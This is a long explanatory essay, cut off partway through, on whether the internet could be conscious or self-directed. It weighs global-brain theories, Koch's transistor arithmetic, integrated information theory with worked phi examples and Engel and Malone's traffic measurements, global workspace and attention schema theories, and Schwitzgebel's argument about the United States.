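# Could the Internet Become Conscious or Self-Directed? Memory, Learning and Control as Conditions of Agency

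## The question, and the network it is asked about

The internet is the worldwide network of computers, links and routers that exchange data by shared protocols. Since the 1990s scientists, philosophers and novelists have asked whether such a network, once large enough, could "wake up". Some mean that it might come to have experiences, others that it might start to act on purposes nobody gave it, and evidence for one claim is often no evidence for the other. Writers also differ on whether "internet" means only the machinery or includes the billions of people who use it, and several well-known answers hold under only one of these definitions.

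### How the internet carries data

Most of what people do online begins and ends in computers at the edge of the network, such as phones, laptops and servers (machines that hold files or run programs for others to use). To send a photograph, a computer cuts the file into packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes each, and puts a header in front of each one. The header holds the numerical addresses of the sender and receiver, along with a counter that limits how many times the packet can be forwarded.

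Routers pass packets between the computers at the edge of the network. A router reads a packet's destination address, looks it up in a table that pairs ranges of addresses with outgoing links, lowers the counter by one and sends the packet down the matching link. It forwards each packet separately, so two pieces of the same photograph may take different routes and arrive in the wrong order. When a link has more traffic than it can carry, the router discards packets. In ordinary forwarding it keeps no copy of what it has sent, and nothing in it corresponds to the photograph as a whole. At the edge, the receiving computer puts the packets back in order and confirms which have arrived, and the sending computer resends the missing ones. This method is called packet switching. The old telephone network instead reserved a path between two callers for as long as they talked.

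Nobody runs the whole internet. It joins tens of thousands of networks, each owned by a provider, university, company or government that buys its own routers and sets its own rules. Routers at the borders between networks exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and each operator's rules determine which of the available routes its routers use. Price and contracts can matter as much as speed in that choice. When a cable breaks, the routers beside it withdraw the routes that ran through it, neighbouring routers update their routing tables, and traffic soon takes another route.

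The new pattern of traffic is the sum of many local computations under rules that operators wrote for their own reasons, and no router has a picture of the best routes for the whole network. From outside, though, the network looks as if it has noticed a fault and decided how to respond. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, in an essay for Times Higher Education, credited the internet with an ability to regulate itself by "dynamically deciding on the best routes". That wording is harmless as shorthand, but whether the combined result of local computations could ever count as the network's own decision is a large part of the dispute.

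The World Wide Web is one of many services that run on top of all this, such as email and video calls. According to the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Tim Berners-Lee laid its foundation in 1991 when he combined a simple format for linked documents with a universal scheme for locating them. A hyperlink is a reference in one document to another and doesn't correspond to a physical wire. This difference matters when people compare the network with a brain. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel likened web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses, though he cautioned against taking this too literally. A writer who counts computers and cables instead is comparing a different network with the brain.

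### Intelligent, conscious, self-directed

Calling the internet intelligent means claiming that it solves problems, and perhaps that it solves them better than its parts could separately. Calling it conscious means claiming that being the internet feels like something. Calling it self-directed means claiming that it is an agent whose goals belong to the whole system and not merely to its users, owners or parts. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue its own goals and adjusts its actions to their effects.

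A chess program can be highly intelligent without being self-directed. It can beat any human player, but it plays only when somebody starts it, pursues a win that its programmers defined, and does nothing to bring about the next game. A person who is dreaming is conscious but does almost nothing to the outside world. A bacterium such as *E. coli* is an agent in a minimal sense, though few biologists suppose that it feels anything. It in effect compares the concentration of sugar around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the level has risen, it tends to keep swimming, and if not, it tumbles sooner into a new direction. It therefore acts to maintain itself and adjusts its actions according to their results.

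The term "self-aware" blurs these distinctions. In *Could the net become self-aware?*, a New Scientist article, Brooks (2009) reported Heylighen's view that consciousness is a set of mechanisms that make information processing more efficient by adding control over which processes get the most resources. On that definition, a network that found gaps in its own knowledge and reorganised itself to fill them would be well on the way to consciousness, whether or not it felt anything. Heylighen was more careful in an interview with Goertzel for H+ Magazine, where he distinguished between subjective experience, conscious awareness and reflection, and critical awareness of one's own thinking. He also dismissed the question of why physical processes feel like anything as badly formulated. So when he agrees that the internet could be conscious, he does not mean that it could feel pain.

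Someone involved in the engineering replied to Brooks on the site Science 2.0. The author pointed out that standards groups already had machines that route around faults and locate services without human help, and predicted that the network would soon anticipate what its users wanted. The author would not call that self-aware but thought the question was one of semantics. This is probably right about the word "self-aware", but it is less convincing about experience, because whether a network can suffer does not depend on how we describe it.

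Most of the argument over self-direction concerns three things that familiar agents have and that, on the usual reply, a network lacks:

- Persistent memory is a lasting record of a system's past that the same system uses to choose its later actions. Storage alone does not qualify, so an archive that nothing consults before acting is no memory in this sense.
- Individual learning is lasting change in one system's behaviour that comes from the results of its own earlier actions. A population can also change because some members multiply and others die out, without any single member having learned a thing.
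- Channelled control is the bringing together of many parts' activity into one course of action for the whole, with or without a central part. A flock of starlings that wheels as one has some of it. A crowd leaving a stadium by twenty gates has very little.

### From the global brain to the waking internet

The idea is older than the internet. Heylighen's history traces the comparison of society to a living body back at least to Aristotle. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer based his sociology on the claim that society is an organism, but he saw a fundamental difference in that an animal's consciousness is concentrated in a small part of its body, while a society's is spread through all its members. In the 1930s, H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human thought and communication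 to form a single layer around the Earth, with a consciousness above that of individuals. Peter Russell named this vision the "global brain" in 1982. Spencer, Teilhard and Russell all treated people as the thinking parts.

They are also people for Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist whose work lies behind most later versions. *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) described evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which a new level of control forms over previously separate systems, as when single cells joined into animals. Turchin saw humanity as a "super-being" with science as its super-brain, and computers mainly as a way to relieve people of routine work. He expected that human nervous systems would one day exchange information directly. He argued that joining them would require some higher system of control over the combined network, and he thought it more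 likely than not that individual minds would then merge into one. His prediction is about connected brains, so a network of routers with nobody attached to it would not fulfil it.

In *Metaman* (1993), the biologist Gregory Stock gave that name to humanity and its technology taken together as one superorganism, in which people correspond to cells and libraries to memory. Users are again part of the system, as they are in Heylighen's work. He defined the global brain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000) as the network that all people on the planet form together with their computers and communication links, and he kept people in his later definitions. He also tried to make the machine part cleverer, and with his student Johan Bollen he designed a web that would learn from its readers' clicks, but in his scheme the purposes came from the readers.

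Goertzel broke with this pattern. His essay, written around 1996, forecast a "global Web mind" that would at first be separate from human beings, who would deal with it through their terminals. It would draw most people into itself only in a later phase. *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001), also by Goertzel, anticipates the same fusion of human and machine intelligence. He therefore needs both meanings of "internet", one for each phase. He also wrote that an arbitrary population of intelligent programs, however large, is no more likely to become a Web brain than randomly wired cortical columns (small blocks of brain tissue) are to become a working cortex. He thought the programs also needed organisation, which he proposed to design.

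Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group in 1996. In their H+ Magazine conversation, Goertzel recalled two disagreements at the group's first workshop, held in Brussels in 2001. Participants disagreed about whether the global brain already existed in roughly its final sense or still had some dramatic transition ahead of it. They also disagreed about whether it would arise by itself from ordinary technical and social activity or whether some group would have to engineer it. Heylighen placed himself in the middle on both questions.

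The view that a higher mind would arise from the internet by itself relies on emergence, the appearance in a whole of behaviour that no part has and nobody designed. Emergence does happen, as in traffic jams, but Heylighen himself pointed out that people who expect a higher mind to emerge seldom explain how or why it would. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, for instance, had suggested that complex systems pass to a new level of organisation at around ten billion components, roughly the number of neurons in a brain and, before long, of people on Earth. By 2011 the accepted count of neurons was nearer a hundred billion, about ten times the proposed threshold, which was therefore never much more than an analogy.

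Around 2009, the popular discussion moved from humanity to hardware. Brooks compared the brain with the internet's "complex network of nodes", both of which hold, process, recall and transmit information, and quoted Goertzel's opinion that the net "might already have a degree of consciousness". He presented people as onlookers who might help the net wake up and who, Heylighen thought, would probably not notice much difference at first. Brooks did not indicate that the global brain in Heylighen's own papers includes people among its parts.

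In the same year the Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer published *Wake*, the first book of a trilogy in which the World Wide Web becomes conscious and, after some learning, the smartest entity on the planet. The users are plainly outside this mind. When the Chinese government cuts off a large part of the internet to hide an incident, the young "Webmind" feels the loss as a shock. Sawyer considers the premise plausible. In Slate's 2012 article *Could the Internet Ever "Wake Up"?*, he said that such a mind would have an unfamiliar psychology because it would be the only one of its kind, whereas each human is one of seven billion.

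The main scientific source in that article was Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has long studied the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. Koch favours a theory that ties consciousness to integrated information, or phi, a measure of how much information the states of a whole system carry about each other beyond what its separate parts carry. He told Slate that the internet could in principle be conscious and that "even today it might 'feel like something'" to be it. He considered only the network, not its users, and estimated its complexity by multiplying the number of computers by the number of transistors in each. Koch also distinguished experience from purpose. He thought a conscious internet might feel something like pain in a large power failure but still have none of the survival instincts that evolution gave to animals.

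The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Koch that the network is the right kind of stuff for a planetary mind, but thought it "unlikely in the extreme" that the internet had any consciousness, because brains are organised for particular purposes and the internet developed to serve different ones. The physicist Sean Carroll was sceptical on similar grounds. All of them were discussing the network's machinery, as was the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a short passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

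### With the users or without them

On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen distinguished two meanings of "global brain". In the "narrow sense" it is a set of algorithms that make the web more intelligent, and in the wider sense it is the worldwide community that interacts through the internet. He wrote that the community was slowly becoming aware of itself, but that the algorithms could not monitor their own working. He saw no obstacle in principle to building in that ability.

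Heylighen's reassurance about control depends on the same choice. He argued that the global brain cannot escape human control because the people in it control it, and it would cease to exist if they all stopped using the network. This is true almost by definition for the community, but not for the algorithms. Heylighen partly conceded this when he warned that anyone who gave the narrow global brain a capacity to improve itself would have to make sure it did not develop in an unwanted direction.

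If the system includes its users, it has experience, memory and purposes because people have them. A claim about the whole system must then point to something beyond what its members contribute. Heylighen offered the grief at Princess Diana's death as an example of a feeling in the global brain. Millions of people did grieve, and the media made them do it together, but the example doesn't require anything besides those people to have grieved. The corresponding question about action is whether there is collective agency, meaning agency that belongs to the group as a whole beyond that of its members. Heylighen's comparison here was with the market, which serves buyers' desires but also produces booms and busts that hardly anyone wants. These are clearly emergent, but they aren't goals, because nothing in the market works to bring about the next bust.

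Heylighen, a proponent of the wider version, gave evidence against it in his history of the idea. He noted that separate organisms have rarely fused into a larger one, because members who take the benefits and leave the work to others tend to wreck the arrangement unless strong controls restrain them. He concluded that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism, but forecast, perhaps correctly, that shared culture and better communication would help.

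Without the users, the network has to supply everything itself. Sejnowski observed that internet traffic falls at sunset and rises again at sunrise, and compared this daily rhythm with that of a living body. The rhythm comes from the people using the internet. So does much else that seems lifelike about it, including nearly all the purposes for which packets are sent. Considering the machinery alone is therefore the stricter test, and from here on "the internet" means only the machinery unless users or companies are named.

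AI agents make this division harder to maintain. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. In 2000, Heylighen imagined software "agents" that would learn a reader's tastes and fetch suitable web pages for that reader. The newer programs take the reader's place. They sit at the edge of the network and send requests through the same routers as everyone else. A network could therefore have memory, learning and something like purposes at its edge with no people in it.

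## The argument from size and connection

Koch's case for a conscious internet starts from a calculation that Slate reported in 2012. Several billion computers with a few hundred million transistors (electronic switches) each have about 10¹⁸ transistors in total. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells act on each other, so the internet had a thousand times as many transistors as a brain has synapses. In November 2013 he told Wired that ten billion computers with a couple of billion transistors each made at least 10¹⁹, or ten thousand times the number of synapses (answer copied to a mailing list by Carvalho, 2014). The tenfold increase came from Koch's more generous estimates of the number of computers and the transistors in each, not from a year's growth of the internet.

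The multiplication supports one premise of a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A system is conscious if it is complex enough and its parts interact in the right way.
2. The material of the parts makes no difference.
3. The internet has more parts than a brain has synapses, and its parts interact.
4. The internet could therefore be conscious, and perhaps already is.

Koch defended the premise about materials in an interview, *The Nature of Consciousness* (2012). He argued that reproducing the interactions of neurons in silicon would reproduce consciousness too, unless the brain had some magic substance attached to it, which no scientist believes. His example of the Milky Way in the same interview counts against his own arithmetic. The galaxy contains a hundred billion suns, but their number is irrelevant because they interact very simply compared with neurons.

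Koch's total has a similar weakness. Almost every transistor acts only on other transistors in the same machine, and the total would stay the same if somebody unplugged every network cable on Earth. Yet Koch told Wired that if the internet were down it "wouldn't feel like anything anymore", and compared this with his own dreamless sleep. His argument therefore depends on the connections between computers, and he was less sure about those. He noted that our brains are connected all the time, whereas computers on the internet switch rapidly from one connection to another. He said that whether the internet was more complex than a brain depended on its degree of integration.

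The brain is good evidence against judging consciousness by the number of parts a system has. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) reports that 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which helps to control movement. (Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, is the main developer of the theory that Koch favours.) People who lose part or nearly all of the cerebellum slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they do not report that their consciousness has diminished. About four fifths of the brain's nerve cells therefore seem to contribute little or nothing to experience.

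The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied to Koch on Science 2.0, asking whether ecosystems shouldn't be conscious too if complexity is all it takes. He also asked which principle Koch meant when he said that the internet could "in principle" be conscious, and suspected that the phrase meant only that Koch could think of no reason why not. The ecosystem objection defeats the argument from the count alone, but it is less effective against Koch's full premise, which also requires the right kind of connection. The following year, Koch told Wired that in the case of a forest, one has to compare how richly each tree is integrated within itself with how strongly the trees affect each other. That answer depends on whether the measure of integration is sound.

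### Measuring integration

Integrated information is meant to be that measure. A system scores highly if it can be in many different states and if its parts depend on each other. A digital camera with a million light sensors can distinguish 2^1,000,000 scenes, but each sensor responds to its own patch of light regardless of the others, so the camera's integrated information is zero. The example appears in Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, which also gives a formula:

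phi = Σₖ H(Mₖ at t₀ | Mₖ at t₁) − H(X at t₀ | X at t₁)

Here X is the whole system, the Mₖ are its parts under a chosen division, and t₀ and t₁ are an earlier and a later time. H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss that nobody has seen has one bit. The vertical bar means "given", so the first term adds up the uncertainty about each part's earlier state given only that part's later state. The second term is the uncertainty about the whole's earlier state given the whole's later state. Phi is the difference, and it is large when the whole reveals a lot about its past that the parts, taken separately, do not.

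Suppose two machines each hold one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chances, and swap bits at every step. After a swap, the first machine holds the bit that was in the second, so someone who sees only the first machine learns nothing about what it held before. That is one bit of uncertainty, and the second machine adds another, so the sum over the parts is 2 bits. Someone who sees both machines can reverse the swap and recover the earlier state, so the uncertainty about the whole is 0 and phi is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

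If each machine instead keeps its own bit, its present state completely reveals its past state. Both terms are 0, so phi is 0. The two systems have the same number of parts, and both preserve all their information. The only difference is that the machines in the first system affect each other.

Two machines that swap bits do nothing intelligent, yet their phi is 2 bits, the highest possible for a two-bit system of this kind. A system can therefore have a high phi without having intelligence, let alone purpose.

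Phi also depends on how the system is divided into parts. Suppose four machines form two pairs, where the machines in each pair swap states and the pairs don't interact. Phi is 4 if each machine counts as a part, because each machine's present state leaves one bit of uncertainty about its past, but 0 if each pair counts as a part, because a pair's past state can be worked out from its present one. Tononi's theory requires dividing the system into the two parts that are most nearly independent, which here are the pairs. Phi is therefore 0, as it should be, since nothing unites the four machines into one system.

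### Measuring the internet

David Engel and Thomas Malone, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a version of phi to real internet traffic. Their data came from a monitor in San Jose on one commercial backbone link, a high-capacity line that carries traffic between networks. They took one minute of traffic from each of twelve dates, about six months apart, between August 2008 and March 2014. Each record lists the packets that crossed the link, with the sender and receiver addresses disguised. Between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent packets in the minutes they studied.

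No known method can compute phi for that many machines, so they worked with samples of 100. They built each sample by starting at a random machine and repeatedly moving to one that the current machine had sent packets to, with a 15 per cent chance at each step of returning to the start. They then divided the minute into intervals of 100 milliseconds and marked each machine 1 if it had sent a packet during an interval and 0 otherwise. They chose 100 milliseconds because it gave the highest average phi, and found it reassuring that a packet takes about that long to travel one way. For each date they averaged the results over 100 samples.

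Phi rose over the six years. Because every sample had the same number of machines, the internet's growth in size can't explain the rise directly. The trend held when Engel and Malone tried steps of 50 and 150 milliseconds, samples of 150 and 200 machines, only the first ten million packets of each minute, and two other ways of building a sample by following packets. It disappeared when they picked 100 machines entirely at random. They had expected this, because machines picked at random from several hundred thousand rarely interact. That explanation is fair, but it means the rise took place within clusters of machines that were already in contact, so it isn't evidence that the network as a whole became more unified.

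The raw figures did not rise smoothly, because measured phi fell noticeably when the monitor's operators upgraded its hardware between September 2011 and March 2012. Engel and Malone added a term to their statistical model that allowed for a single drop at that point, and extended the earlier trend across it. The correction is reasonable, since they had independent reason to think that the equipment had caused the fall. But it leaves only seven dates on one side of the break and five on the other, and it would also have removed any real fall in phi that happened at the same time.

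Their version of phi also differs from the theory's. It uses regression to estimate how much better the state of the whole sample predicts its state at another time than each machine's own record does. A sample of 100 machines can be divided in two in too many ways to find the weakest division, so they counted every machine as a separate part. As the example of the two pairs shows, that method can give a high score to a network of isolated fragments. When they compared the two methods on groups of up to 14 Wikipedia editors, the scores correlated strongly (r = 0.83), but this doesn't show that the methods would agree on internet traffic. The calculation also failed or gave impossible values in two thirds of cases at first. They fixed this by dropping the machines whose activity varied least and trying again, about twice on average.

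A list of ones and zeros can't show what a machine sent, or why. It can show that activity at one machine tends to precede activity at another, but this can happen even if neither influences the other. If a third computer issues a random prompt at every step, and one machine responds at once and another a step later, the first machine's past state predicts the second's present state. The formula then gives the pair 1 bit, although neither affects the other. People constantly prompt machines on the internet in a similar way. Someone who opens a web page sets off activity on several servers within a fraction of a second. Engel and Malone accordingly described their subject as groups of "computers and people". Calculating phi for the machines alone would require separating their effects from those of people, and the record gives no way to do that.

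Two other results in the same paper help interpret the trend. Among 68 groups of four people who worked on shared tasks, those with higher phi tended to perform better (r = 0.37), and groups of Wikipedia editors with higher phi tended to write better articles. So phi, as calculated there, seems to measure something like collaboration. In an earlier draft with the same title, Engel and Malone (2017) speculated that if the internet is in some sense conscious, its level of consciousness should be increasing, which fitted their results. The published paper omits this passage.

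### Why the theory counts against the internet

Although Koch based his remarks on integrated information theory, the theory gives strong reasons to think that the internet is not conscious. It starts from features that every experience is supposed to have and derives what a physical system needs in order to be conscious. One feature is unity, so a person who reads "honeymoon" doesn't have one experience of "honey" and another of "moon". The theory therefore requires that any cut through the system would change how it works, and that each part both affects the rest and is affected by it.

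Another feature of experience is that it has definite borders. This is the basis for the exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the highest phi among overlapping systems is conscious. Tononi and Koch explained it with two people in conversation. They influence each other, so the pair has some integrated information, but far less than either brain. There are therefore two experiences, and the pair has none of its own. The same reasoning rules out a mind of the United States, whatever its 300 million citizens do together. In one of Tononi and Koch's diagrams, five clusters with a phi of 0.19 each form a larger system with a phi of 0.03, so only the clusters count as conscious.

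Exclusion rules out a conscious internet that includes its users, just as it rules out a group mind, because the whole would need more phi than a human brain. It is less decisive against the machinery alone, which would only need more phi than the computers in it. Tononi and Koch believe that computers have almost no phi, so the internet would need very little to exceed them. They suspect that a digital computer breaks up into many tiny systems, because each transistor receives signals from few others and passes them on to few others.

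The internet probably fails this test because its parts affect each other too slowly. The theory assigns a system one timescale, the one at which its parts have the most power over each other, and Tononi and Koch say that for a computer this is one tick of its clock. In a processor that runs at three billion ticks a second, a signal can travel at most ten centimetres between ticks. On that scale a server in another city has no effect, and the internet is no more integrated than a heap of sand. The theory would assign the network a slower timescale only if the slower, network-wide interactions had more power than the fast ones inside each chip. That seems unlikely when packets take a tenth of a second to arrive and alter only a small part of what a machine is doing. Nobody can settle this by calculation, since, as Tononi and Koch concede, it isn't practically possible to determine phi precisely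 for any realistic system.

Software can't make up the difference, because the theory concerns how physical parts affect each other. Koch (2019), in *Proust among the Machines*, compared a computer simulation of a brain to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. The computer's phi would stay tiny whether it calculated taxes or simulated every neuron in a brain. Even an ingenious program running on a million servers would therefore not make the internet conscious. Pigliucci had used a similar argument against Koch in 2012. Following the philosopher John Searle, he pointed out that simulating every reaction in photosynthesis produces no sugar.

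Because the theory requires physical causation, its phi also differs from the phi that Engel and Malone measured. In principle, one finds the theory's phi by putting a system into every possible state and observing what follows. A silent neuron contributes as much as a firing one if it could have fired, but nothing if a drug has disabled it, even though it is equally silent in both cases. The San Jose records, by contrast, contain a 0 both for a machine that is ready to send but has nothing to send and for one that is switched off.

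### How Koch's position changed

In 2012 Koch thought that the internet might already feel like something, and in 2013 he said so more firmly. "According to my version of panpsychism," he told Wired, "it feels like something to be the internet". (Panpsychism is the view that mind exists throughout nature.) In the same interview he used the exclusion postulate to explain why America isn't conscious, but he did not apply it to the internet's computers. Per Square Mile's *A Neuroscientist’s Radical Theory of How Networks Become Conscious* (2013) reprints his answer about America, where he said that no "Übermind" unites two people who talk to each other.

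He came close to doing so two months later. In *Is Consciousness Universal?* (Scientific American, January 2014), he asked why consciousness, if it is everywhere, should not animate "the iPhone, the Internet or the United States of America". His answer for the United States was exclusion. He now wrote that any experience the internet had was "completely speculative", though "certainly conceivable". He repeated the count of 10¹⁹ transistors and added the condition that the causal relations among them must give rise to integrated information.

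By May 2014 Koch had co-written a draft paper, "Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere" (Tononi and Koch, 2014), whose abstract states that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even if they behaved exactly as people do. The published version of 2015 keeps this conclusion, as does Koch's 2019 article. None of this is an explicit retraction of what he said about the internet. But a network of computers that have almost no phi, joined by links far weaker than their internal wiring, is a poor candidate for consciousness under the theory he now defends.

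Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, predicted that people would eventually create consciousness artificially. In 2019 Koch still thought this possible with neuromorphic hardware, chips whose physical wiring imitates a nervous system. In 2014 he had called panpsychism an elegant explanation for the existence of experience, but Mind Matters (2021) quotes him as saying that integrated information theory is scientific, "unlike panpsychism".

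### How much weight the theory can bear

The best evidence for the theory comes from sleeping, anaesthetised and brain-damaged people. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain from outside the skull and record the electrical response. The response is widespread and varied in conscious people, but stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. By 2015, a score based on this difference had been high in every conscious person tested and distinctly lower whenever consciousness was lost. This is impressive, and useful for patients who can't speak. However, the score measures how complex the response is, and many theories could accept that a conscious brain responds in complex ways. It doesn't test exclusion or the theory's claims about computers.

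Those claims are hard to test. According to Tononi and Koch, for any network with feedback one can build another without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited number of steps. The second network would have zero phi and no experience. No behaviour could distinguish it from the first, so anyone who doubts the theory has no obvious experiment to run. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience, and the dispute continued in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. The label seems too harsh, because the theory makes some risky predictions about brains.

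A large collaboration tested several of these predictions alongside predictions from global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. The results, published in Nature in 2025, challenged both theories. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. The results fit some of the theory's other predictions better, and its supporters did not regard the missing synchrony as a refutation.

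Critics also object that the theory implies that the wrong systems are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, wired in a regular pattern and doing nothing of interest, would have more phi than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Under the theory, then, whether the internet is conscious depends on its physical layout to a degree that most people find hard to believe. If engineers rebuilt its hardware as one enormous grid, the internet might become conscious even if it did less than it does now.

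Exclusion also has strange consequences. In their 2017 draft, Engel and Malone imagined an online democracy that binds its citizens ever more closely. When the group's phi passed that of its individual members, every citizen would suddenly become unconscious, even if little had changed in their brains. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already raised the same worry. Tononi and Koch accept abrupt changes of this kind. They predict that if a surgeon gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain, one mind would at some point suddenly split into two.

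Engel and Malone suggested that a revised theory might weaken or drop the exclusion postulate, so that a conscious group could have conscious members. That would remove one obstacle to a conscious internet. But without exclusion, any system with some integrated information would have some experience, so two people on the telephone would have experience as a pair as well as individually. Calling the internet conscious would then hardly distinguish it from a telephone conversation.

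If the whole theory is false, its argument against a conscious internet would fail. Koch's original argument would also fail, because it relies on the theory to define the right kind of complexity. Without another definition, the internet's 10¹⁹ transistors are no better evidence of a mind than the Milky Way's hundred billion stars.

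## What other theories of consciousness say about a network

Integrated information theory is unusual in ignoring what a system achieves. Several rival theories hold that a system is conscious because of what it does with information, whatever it is made of. Under these theories, the right software might be enough to make the internet conscious, but each theory requires the internet to carry out a particular kind of process.

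### A stage that every part can see

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls it probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. Many specialised systems in the brain work at the same time, mostly without any experience. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a small shared "workspace" and the brain broadcasts it to all these systems.

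The neuroscientist Michael Graziano describes the competition between brain signals in *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017). When someone looks at an apple and a sandwich on a table, the brain signals for the two objects suppress each other, and a sudden movement or a decision to concentrate can change which one wins. If the apple wins, its signal grows stronger, the brain processes it in more detail, and it reaches the systems that handle memory and decisions. If a bear then walks in, its signal replaces the apple's. Signals that lose can still have some influence. For example, if something green flashes at the edge of people's vision, they are more likely to name green when asked for a colour, even if they don't know why.

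A network would therefore need a place with very limited capacity, and whatever got into it would have to change what the rest of the network did. Packet delivery doesn't work this way. Packets compete for space at a busy router, which discards those that don't fit, but each packet that gets through goes down one link towards one address. Routing updates are closer to a broadcast, because news of a lost route can spread across the whole internet and change the tables of distant routers. But these updates don't have to compete with each other, since thousands about different addresses can spread at once, and each changes only the entries for its own addresses.

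A viral video has won a competition for human attention, and people are the ones who laugh at it or change their plans. The servers that deliver it may make extra copies closer to its viewers, as they would for any popular file, but they otherwise work as before. Even if users count as part of the system, one video doesn't displace all the others, because different videos are spreading in other countries and languages at the same time.

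A social media feed has a bottleneck because a ranking program picks a few posts out of thousands. But it usually picks them separately for each user, so a feed with a billion users has a billion separate selections instead of one that everyone shares. A front page that was the same for everyone would fit the theory better, though its readers would still do most of the processing.

None of this prevents somebody from building a workspace on the internet. Baars took the idea partly from computer programs in which specialised routines read from and wrote to a common "blackboard". Schwitzgebel reports that Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. Graziano agrees that engineers could easily build a machine that broadcasts its strongest signals, and thinks they arguably already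 have. He considers this a problem for the theory because he sees no reason such a machine would claim to have an experience.

### A model of one's own attention

Graziano's alternative, attention schema theory, tries to explain that claim. Graziano and Webb introduce it in *Understanding Consciousness by Building It* with an imaginary robot looking at an apple. The robot is first given an internal model of the apple, a constantly updated description of its shape, colour and position. It is then given a language system that can search this model, so the robot can say what is in front of it. If someone asks whether it is aware of the apple, the robot cannot answer, because it has information about apples but none about "you" or "aware".

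Adding a model of the robot itself lets it describe its body and habits, but not its mental relation to the apple. For that it needs an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention. The schema leaves out the mechanism, just as the brain's model of an arm leaves out the tendons. It describes something inside the robot that takes hold of the apple and has no physical properties. The robot therefore reports a non-physical awareness, and cannot tell that it is describing a simplified model of its own computing.

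The brain would have a practical reason to build this sketch, because it needs to control attention and, according to control theory, a controller works better if it has a model of what it controls. Graziano and Webb describe tests of this idea in which a dot flashed to the left or right of a screen and a letter then appeared on one side. People identified the letter faster when it appeared where the dot had been, and the time saved showed how much attention the dot had attracted. Dots that people said they had not seen still attracted attention, but that attention was less steady over time and more sensitive to the dot's brightness, as one would expect from a controller that has lost its model. The results fit the theory, but they would also fit other theories in which awareness helps to control attention, so they do not show that awareness consists of a model.

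The internet contains models used for control. A sending computer estimates how much traffic a path can take and slows down when packets go missing, and a company may map the load on every link in its private network. These models describe traffic, but none of them represents the attention of the internet as a whole, and without a workspace the internet probably has no such attention. The network also holds millions of sentences in which somebody claims to be aware. These aren't evidence that the network is aware, because they don't come from a model of its own attention.

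So the internet is not conscious under this theory. But Graziano says the theory "emphatically does not explain how we have a subjective experience", only why a brain claims to have one and cannot tell the difference. Readers who think there is more to experience than that claim can accept the whole theory and still wonder whether the internet feels anything.

Graziano has also used the internet to argue against explaining consciousness by the integration of information alone. In *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013), he challenged those who hold this view to say why the internet and the American income tax code are not conscious, since both are complicated and highly integrated. In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness*, he adds that a brain could hold a large body of integrated information and still have no basis for concluding that it was aware of any of it.

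The internet example is a weak refutation because it assumes that the internet isn't conscious, which is the point in dispute. Tononi and Koch's version of the theory also provides grounds for giving computer networks a low score. A tax code is a text, and its clauses don't physically affect each other. The challenge is more effective against the looser idea that any large enough mass of connected information will become conscious.

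### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that most people who believe consciousness depends only on how matter is organised should also believe that the United States has its own stream of experience, beyond those of its citizens.

His first two premises are modest. The first is that rabbits are conscious, since their brains and bodies are a lot like ours. The second is that aliens who talked, joked and wrote philosophy as we do would also be conscious, even if they had a very different physiology, because denying this would be mere prejudice in favour of Earth.

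He imagines two such species. The "Sirian supersquids" have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea while light signals keep their thinking unified. If the supersquids are conscious, a mind can have physical gaps between its parts. The "Antarean antheads" look like woolly mammoths and behave like people, but they have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The antheads admire Shakespeare's plays, though no single insect knows anything about him. If antheads are conscious too, animals can be the parts of a mind. Rabbits are conscious without being clever, so a group of this kind would not have to be clever to be conscious either.

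The last premise is that the United States is such a group. Schwitzgebel estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, from 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what these cells receive counts as information from other people, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections:

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

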